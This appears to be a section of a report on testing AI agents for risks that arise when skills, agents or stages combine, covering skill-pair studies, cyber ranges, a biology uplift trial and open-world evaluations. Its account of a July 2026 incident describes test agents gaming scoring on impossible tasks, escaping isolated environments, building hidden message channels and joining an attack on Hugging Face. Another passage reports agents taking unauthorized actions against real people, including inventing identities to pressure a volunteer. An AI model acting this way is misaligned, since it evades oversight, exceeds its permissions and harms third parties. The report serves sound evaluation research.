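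### Testing skills alone and together

Many agents can load skills, which are add-ons containing instructions and often code. A skill might let an agent search a company's files or manage a calendar. Security checks usually examine skills one at a time, but two studies from June 2026 looked at pairs of skills.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built 150 test cases, each with two skills. The first skill could only look for things, such as files or devices, and the second could act on them. The researchers ran nine models five times per case in a simulated environment. They counted a run as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on a target it had found during the run.

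With only the first skill, no run was harmful. With only the second, 1.4% were, on average. With both skills and neutral instructions, the average was 33.6%, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Second skill alone | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
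| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The scoring rule almost guarantees scores near zero for each skill alone, because an agent with only the search skill can't change anything, and an agent without it has little chance of finding the target. The combined scores are more informative, because an agent with both skills could still have declined to connect them. Explicitly telling the agents to use both skills raised the average only to 35.9%, so they mostly made the connection without being told.

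In another test, combining two skills changed what models decided to do. Xie and colleagues asked five models to install a harmful skill, with and without a favorable report from an earlier security-review skill. The average installation rate was 1.1% without the report and 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 never installed the skill without the report and always did with it. The models were able to install the skill in both cases, so a test of capabilities alone would not have predicted the difference.

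These results come from simulated environments that lack the permission checks and other protections a real product may have. They show that a combination can matter greatly for some models, but they don't measure how often real users install such pairs.

### Screening a large collection of skills

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how common risky pairs are. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and scanned each for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also listed ten combinations of capabilities they considered dangerous. For example, a skill that can both read files and send data could leak private information.

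Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of the ten dangerous combinations of capabilities and passed as individually safe. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of them (22%), the two skills together had every capability in at least one dangerous combination.

This is a count of candidates for closer inspection. The scanner matches words and fragments of code, so it may assign a skill a capability that its documentation only mentions. Even a sentence saying that a skill does not need a password can trigger a match. When both capabilities are real, the two skills may still have no plausible harmful use together.

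Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the flags to estimate how many were valid. About 18% were, after weighting by how common each combination was, with a confidence interval of 11–27%. A pair can match several of the ten combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 flags. If 18% of these flags are valid, that is about 14,400, so at most 7% of all the pairs are risky. Only one person made the final judgments, and that person could see the models' answers first. "Valid" means only that the reviewer found the capabilities real and the harm plausible.

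Wang and colleagues then tested whether installing a flagged pair of skills made models more likely to comply with a harmful request. They gave six models the same explicit request and changed only the installed skills. The flagged pair did not raise compliance: the models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the flagged pair. The models could only write answers and had no tools, so the result concerns their willingness to comply rather than their ability to carry out the request.

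The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. In the control, the request already stated the harmful action, so the skills added nothing to the model's decision. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, one skill supplied a target or a reason that the agent otherwise lacked. A combination is most likely to matter when one part provides something another part needs.

The screening is also limited by its list of dangerous combinations. Wang and colleagues leave groups of three skills to later work, but screening them against the current list would find little new. Every three-capability combination on the list contains a two-capability combination that is also listed, so any group of safe skills that matches the list already contains a flagged pair. Finding a danger that requires three skills would first mean adding a combination of three capabilities with no dangerous pair inside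 it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing individually began acting together. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI, each run was supposed to have its own isolated environment, and the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But the agents could all install software through the same internal service, and they found a way to leave each other messages there.

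METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. After some agents reached the public internet, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13.

Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had tasks that had been made impossible by mistake. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. Their written reasoning shows that they also expected the scoring system to check how they got those answers. The attack grew out of efforts to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

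The agents also divided the work. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so others could use the results. METR concludes that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

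METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and they say these agents are often unreliable. The investigators also lacked a small part of the communication. The counts are therefore approximate, but the records leave little doubt that the agents under investigation cooperated on a large scale.

Individual agents completed some of the important steps alone. OpenAI describes two agents that independently took control of the machines hosting their test environments, one of which then got past the controls on internet access. Strong individual skills and cooperation both contributed to the incident.

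The intrusion also differs from Spera's example because only two models powered its hundreds of agents, so the agents had essentially the same abilities. In Spera's calculation, combining two identical sets of capabilities adds nothing. These agents gained from combining because they had different information and could try many things at once. An evaluator who lists only each model's skills would miss both advantages.

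### What single-agent tests could have shown

ExploitGym was meant to measure how well an agent could find and exploit flaws by itself. OpenAI could have inferred from a high score that a single agent might break out of a weak test environment. The score would not have shown how hundreds of agents would share discoveries and assign each other work, because the test was designed to prevent them from communicating. Once they did communicate, the scores also became harder to interpret, since an agent could succeed with help from others.

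Tests of single agents could also have shown how a model reacts to an impossible task. In fact, agents had already given OpenAI several warnings during training and testing:

- **May 8:** An agent with an accidentally impossible task tried to reach the internet through the shared software service.
- **May 12–13:** Another agent left a note there asking for a file, and other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.
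- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet, partly with information from the notes. Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and internet use.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that it was not necessary to stop the run.
- **July 4–5:** Agent activity caused the service to fail. Staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline.
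- **July 7–8:** After OpenAI had made repairs, testing resumed. A day later, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

By late June, some people at OpenAI had already seen the combination of many agents and a shared service. OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

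An evaluator who had written down "several agents that can all write to one service" could have tested that combination deliberately, with a few agents and much stronger containment. The test might have shown whether the agents would use the service to communicate. The evaluator still could not have been sure what 1,200 agents would do with the same opportunity.

Training may have contributed too. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board existed. The model may have learned during that training to look for such a channel. If so, tests of an earlier version would have missed the behavior.

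A year before the incident, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warned that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection of agents. They described six ways in which a group can fail:

- One agent's errors spread to others.
- Agents misunderstand each other or lose information.
- Agents built on similar models share the same weakness.
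- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes.
- Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or want.
- Agents pursue separate goals that lead to a poor result for the group.

The report deliberately focused on unreliable agents, the main concern for most organizations at the time. At Hugging Face, the harm came from agents that cooperated effectively toward a goal nobody had authorized. The general warning was correct, but an evaluator who tested only for these six problems could have missed the one that occurred.

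### Searching for combinations nobody has named

Tests can detect a compositional risk mainly when someone has already identified the combination. An evaluator can then put the parts together in a contained environment and observe the result. For skills, even an automatic check helps. The checker that Wang and colleagues propose takes less than a millisecond to compare a new skill with those already installed, but it recognizes only the ten combinations on its list.

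Without a name, the evaluator has to search, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly:

| Components | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 651 | 211,575 | 45,770,725 |

With 20 components and 100 runs for each combination, an evaluator would need 19,000 runs to test every pair and another 114,000 to test every triple. If order matters, there are twice as many pairs and six times as many triples.

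Small risks also add up over many combinations. Xie and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one combination causes harm, using the same formula that applies to repeated attempts. If each combination has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, the overall chance is about 17% for 190 pairs and 68% for 1,140 triples. The formula assumes that combinations are independent, but real ones share components, so these figures are only illustrative.

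Software testers face the same growth in numbers. A program with 20 on-off settings has more than a million possible configurations, and some failures occur only when particular settings coincide. In interaction testing, each test covers many combinations at once. With three settings, four tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four possible ways:

| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
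|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For 20 settings, eight well-chosen tests do the same for all 190 pairs. But no test in the table has all three settings on, so testers would miss a failure that requires all three.

Testers accept this because most software failures involve few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared failures in several kinds of software. One or two factors were enough to trigger about 70% of the failures in a web server, 76% in a browser and 97% in medical devices. No failure in these three groups required more than six.

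It is unclear how well this pattern applies to AI agents. Ordinary software failures are accidents, whereas an agent pursuing a goal may keep adding steps until something works. An attack that needs five things at once would never appear in tests of pairs. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so each of the eight tests would need many repetitions.

If an agent fails to cause harm when given all 20 components at once, that one failure is weak evidence that no combination is dangerous. It would rule out every smaller combination only if extra components could never reduce what an agent can do, but they can distract a model or make it more cautious. In the control by Wang and colleagues, models complied less often with skills installed than with none. An agent that has every component may also not discover the dangerous combination in the time allowed.

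All of these methods also start from a list of components. OpenAI knew that its agents shared a software service, but it had provided the service for installing software, not for communication. A tester who listed only that intended purpose would have had no reason to test the service with a second agent. Planned end-to-end tests can reveal some unintended uses if someone reads the records of what the agents did.

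Developers can also reduce the number of combinations that need testing by separating components into groups that can't interact. Dividing 20 components into five groups of four, for example, leaves only 30 pairs and 20 triples. This helps only if the groups really are separate, and OpenAI had believed that its agents were isolated from each other.

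## Testing the whole chain and comparing it with the stages

An end-to-end test directly measures how well a model completes the whole chain, which stage scores can only estimate. Evaluators have run a few such tests in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. In each field, other tests had already measured some of the separate skills, so it is possible to check whether those results would have predicted the end-to-end result.

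### A 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of the kind security specialists call a cyber range. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts without any passwords. To finish, the agent has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

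*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. No model's context can hold that much, so software condenses the earlier part of the run to let the agent continue.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

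The three complete runs account for most of the difference between those averages. They contributed 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16. The newer model got about as far as the older one in most of its runs and completed the rest. An average alone doesn't show this pattern, since a model that finished half its runs and failed at the first step in the others would also average 16.

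The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of 32 isn't necessarily halfway to a successful attack. The average number of steps completed is most useful when comparing models that never finish, or when a person could take over where the model stops.

Ten runs give only a rough completion rate. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 31%, so the completion counts alone don't prove that Mythos Preview is better at completing the chain.

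In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as the earlier version. The difference could be chance. If both versions had the same true success rate, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The newer version's results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement. It finished 3 of 10 runs there, and no model had finished that range before.

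Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The number of steps is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure showed almost nothing about its ability to attack that equipment. A stage test could have measured that ability by starting the model from a prepared state.

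### Predicting the attack from single tasks

AISI also gives models self-contained hacking tasks that each test a particular skill. These tasks are not the steps of the range, so multiplying their success rates can't strictly test the milestone method. But an evaluator without a range might have had to rely on these tasks.

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. If each of the range's nine milestones were as hard as an average expert-level task, and the results were independent, the model would finish the range about 6% of the time (0.73^9). But it also solved AISI's six longest tasks, which each take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt. An evaluator who relied on those six would have expected it to finish almost every run. The measured rates of 30% and 60% lie between these two predictions, which are too far apart to be useful.

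Single tasks were better at ranking the models, since the two with the best scores were also the first to complete the attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on various single tasks and was the second model to finish the attack, in 2 of 10 runs. AISI's May results give 3 of 10. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71% on expert-level tasks in AISI's tests and Mythos Preview 69%, slightly below AISI's earlier figure. GPT-5.4 scored 52% and had not finished the attack in ten runs.

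Easier tasks would not have revealed this difference between the models. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. When several models do well on the same tasks, we can't tell from their scores which one will handle a long attack.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. The failures it describes suggest the opposite, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its separate scores imply. Single-task tests can underestimate risk for other reasons, such as an agent finding a route that avoids a hard task.

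### What the range leaves out

The range has no active defenders, lacks some common security tools, and doesn't penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. It can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

Other evaluators have begun to fill this gap. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab tested agents on realistic websites and internal networks. Agents exploited real weaknesses and sometimes got past defenses on individual machines, but they left warning signs under defensive pressure. They also struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in, and their results varied greatly from run to run.

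RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends testing against active defenders. In its tests, one AI model built on the progress a different model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. An attacker may therefore not need one model that can complete the whole chain. A system that was attacked before and only partly repaired is a real-world example of a prepared state.

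The token limit can affect the result as much as the defenses do. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Every run would have failed under AISI's usual limit for single tasks, 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving with larger budgets at 100 million tokens, so its 3 successes in 10 don't show the most it could do.

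### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with practical laboratory work, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The companies' usual filters for dangerous biology questions were off.

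The participants worked alone on five tasks, which together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and used a virus common in gene therapy rather than a dangerous one. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
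|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance, but the group with AI models finished this task about six days earlier. The other two core tasks were the bottleneck. Only 4 of the 53 people who completed cell culture in the AI group also completed the other two, compared with 5 of 42 in the internet group.

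AI did little for the final result partly because it helped most with a stage that was already fairly easy. In the recorded conversations, models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, which many people managed without AI. For molecular cloning, the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials.

The trial can't rule out a useful effect on the whole sequence either. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

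Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each step except the last step of molecular cloning. A later analysis combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also compatible with AI having no effect or making success less likely.

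The same analysis estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, although a smaller share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed it. The estimate comes from a statistical model that uses results from the easier tasks to inform its estimates for the harder ones. This is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with all the tasks. But if AI helps with cell culture and not with cloning, the combined estimate overstates how much it helped with the whole sequence.

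### From a written protocol to a finished experiment

The AI Security Institute's earlier study of protocol writing suggested a much larger effect. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In the institute's protocol tests, a score below 5 out of 10 means that the protocol is missing something essential. The institute's researchers tried selected protocols in a laboratory to check whether the scores were realistic.

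Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a probability of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high as 20%. The 4.7 therefore can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.4, which is a ratio of probabilities.

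Even after this correction, the protocol result suggests more help than participants got in the laboratory. The trial's records contain some possible reasons. Forty percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, although heavier users did better in the institute's internal studies.

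The trial also did not test the whole process from end to end. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials, and received ready-made DNA for virus production instead of using what they had made themselves. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not combine the steps into one continuous process. The 5.2% is therefore the share of people who passed three partly separate stages, and a real project might fail when the product of one stage is used in the next. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer models might make fewer of the errors that held people back in cloning.

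### Open-ended AI research

Many AI research benchmarks test separate skills, such as reproducing a published result or making a small model train faster. To test a whole project, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. Researchers who had written the papers graded the results.

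Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but the agents needed no help with the research engineering.

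The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the conclusions too broad. For example, when a few methods failed, one agent concluded that no method of that kind could work.

A list of milestones would have given a much better impression of the agents. The authors praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The experiments ran, and the agents produced finished papers. The problems were mostly in the decisions that connected these stages. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, often after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked.

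The agents' AI reviewers, including a separate copy that saw only the finished paper, raised many of the criticisms the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A test of reviewing alone would have shown that the agents had a useful skill, but not that it did little to improve the papers.

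Here, the stage results would have overstated the agents' capabilities, whereas the milestone method underestimated success in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. In those experiments, the final answer was easy to check and agents could skip milestones, but a research agent can reach every milestone with work too weak to support the final claim.

People who knew the field predicted the result only in part. Before the runs, 12 collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would receive at least a weak acceptance. Most expected problems with creativity and judgment, and 9 of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents solved every technical problem except the bug in the software that ran them.

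Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same weaknesses, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the failures. But the original authors spent months on these questions, and nobody tested how well people would do in six days.

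### Open-world evaluations

The research projects are open-world evaluations, as described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). These are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. Evaluators run them only a few times and judge them mainly by reading a record of what the agent did. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, if they record the help they give.

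In the first case, an agent had to write a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already measured coding, so the case mainly tested whether the agent could handle the forms, certificates, privacy policy and review. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent had lost track of where it kept some login details.

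The records also showed two problems that a pass-or-fail score would have missed. The agent invented a telephone number when filling in a form, and the app had a sound switch that did nothing, though Apple approved it anyway.

An open-world evaluation can show early that something has become possible. If a login screen designed to block software stops an agent, a benchmark might count that as a failure, while an open-world evaluator can help the agent past the screen and see what happens next. The result shows what an agent can do under good conditions, which developers often need to know before those conditions become common.

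One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound for a run of failures. Kapoor and colleagues warn that tests of the whole chain can't rank models cleanly, because two runs of one model may differ more than two models do. Websites change, so another team may be unable to repeat the test. Expert judges are expensive, and someone may have to search hundreds of millions of tokens for the important moments. Human help can also make it unclear how much of the work the model did.

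### Danger, cost and containment

Legal and safety limits shaped even these whole-task tests. AISI built an artificial company as the target, and Hong and colleagues replaced the dangerous virus with a harmless one and left out the purchase of materials. CSIS argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises, and that testers shouldn't try to after recent containment failures.

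Cost limits the number of runs even when the task is legal. The app experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had replied. Another open-world test, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, cost about $20,000. An evaluator needs 368 runs without a success to show with 97.5% confidence that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time. At $20,000 each, those runs would cost more than $7 million.

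Stopping runs early can save money, but AISI found, in work reported with Irregular, that fixed budgets can systematically understate what agents can do. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in one of AISI's collections only when given larger budgets. Such limits affect long chains most, because an agent has to use part of its budget on the early steps before it can attempt the late ones.

A realistic test also gives an agent more ways to do real damage. In July 2026, AISI began a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public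 software project, but the volunteer refused.

OpenAI says the instructions for this exercise specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds, but these written limits were evidently not enough. AISI has since changed the security of its tests and says more work remains.

### Testing adjacent stages together

Evaluators can test two or three neighboring stages in one run when the whole chain is too long or too dangerous to test. The agent starts from a prepared state, finishes the first stage and continues with whatever it has produced. This costs less than a complete run and tests the connection between stages, which separate stage tests skip.

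In the running example, the model succeeded 50% of the time at stage C and 10% at stage D, each from a prepared state. If D is just as easy after the model's own work at C, it should complete both in 5% of joint runs. Suppose the evaluator makes 500 joint runs and sees 10 successes instead of the expected 25. The joint rate is then 2%, and the success rate at D after the model's own C is:

P(D after the model's own C) = 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04

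The prepared state had made D look more than twice as easy as it was. With this figure, the estimate for the whole task falls from 3.6% to 1.4% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.04). A joint rate above 5% would suggest that D is easier than it looked from the prepared state, perhaps because the model learns something at C that helps it at D.

Joint tests save the most runs when every stage is hard. If each of four stages has a 10% success rate and the results are independent, an evaluator needs about 1,000 runs to see ten successes at a pair of stages, and about 100,000 to see ten at the whole task.

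The AI Security Institute's test of plasmid design shows how to add one stage at a time. In the easy version, the model receives reference codes for the DNA sequences and has to retrieve them from a database. In the hard version, it gets only a general description, so it must work out which sequences it needs and then find them. The difference between the two scores shows how much the extra step lowers the model's performance. Neither version tests whether the model can assemble the sequences into a complete design.

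AISI's exercise in July connected three simulated environments and hid the final flag at the end, so an agent had to carry its progress from one to the next. The app experiment combined coding, which benchmarks measure well, with getting a product through someone else's approval process, which they rarely measure. The trial by Hong and colleagues was close to a joint test because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but it supplied the DNA that a real project would have taken from the cloning stage.

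Irregular builds longer combinations of stages in CyScenarioBench and uses attack trees to record what each step requires. The trees show where one step depends on the result of another, which helps an evaluator choose which stages to join. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends a scoring system for single tasks to whole operations of this kind.

Testing neighboring stages in pairs still misses effects that skip a stage. An agent might leave traces at A that do no harm at B or C but alert a defender at D. Tests of A with B, B with C, and C with D could all give accurate results without revealing this. An evaluator who suspects such an effect can add the traces from real runs of A to the prepared state for D, which takes much less work than running the whole chain.
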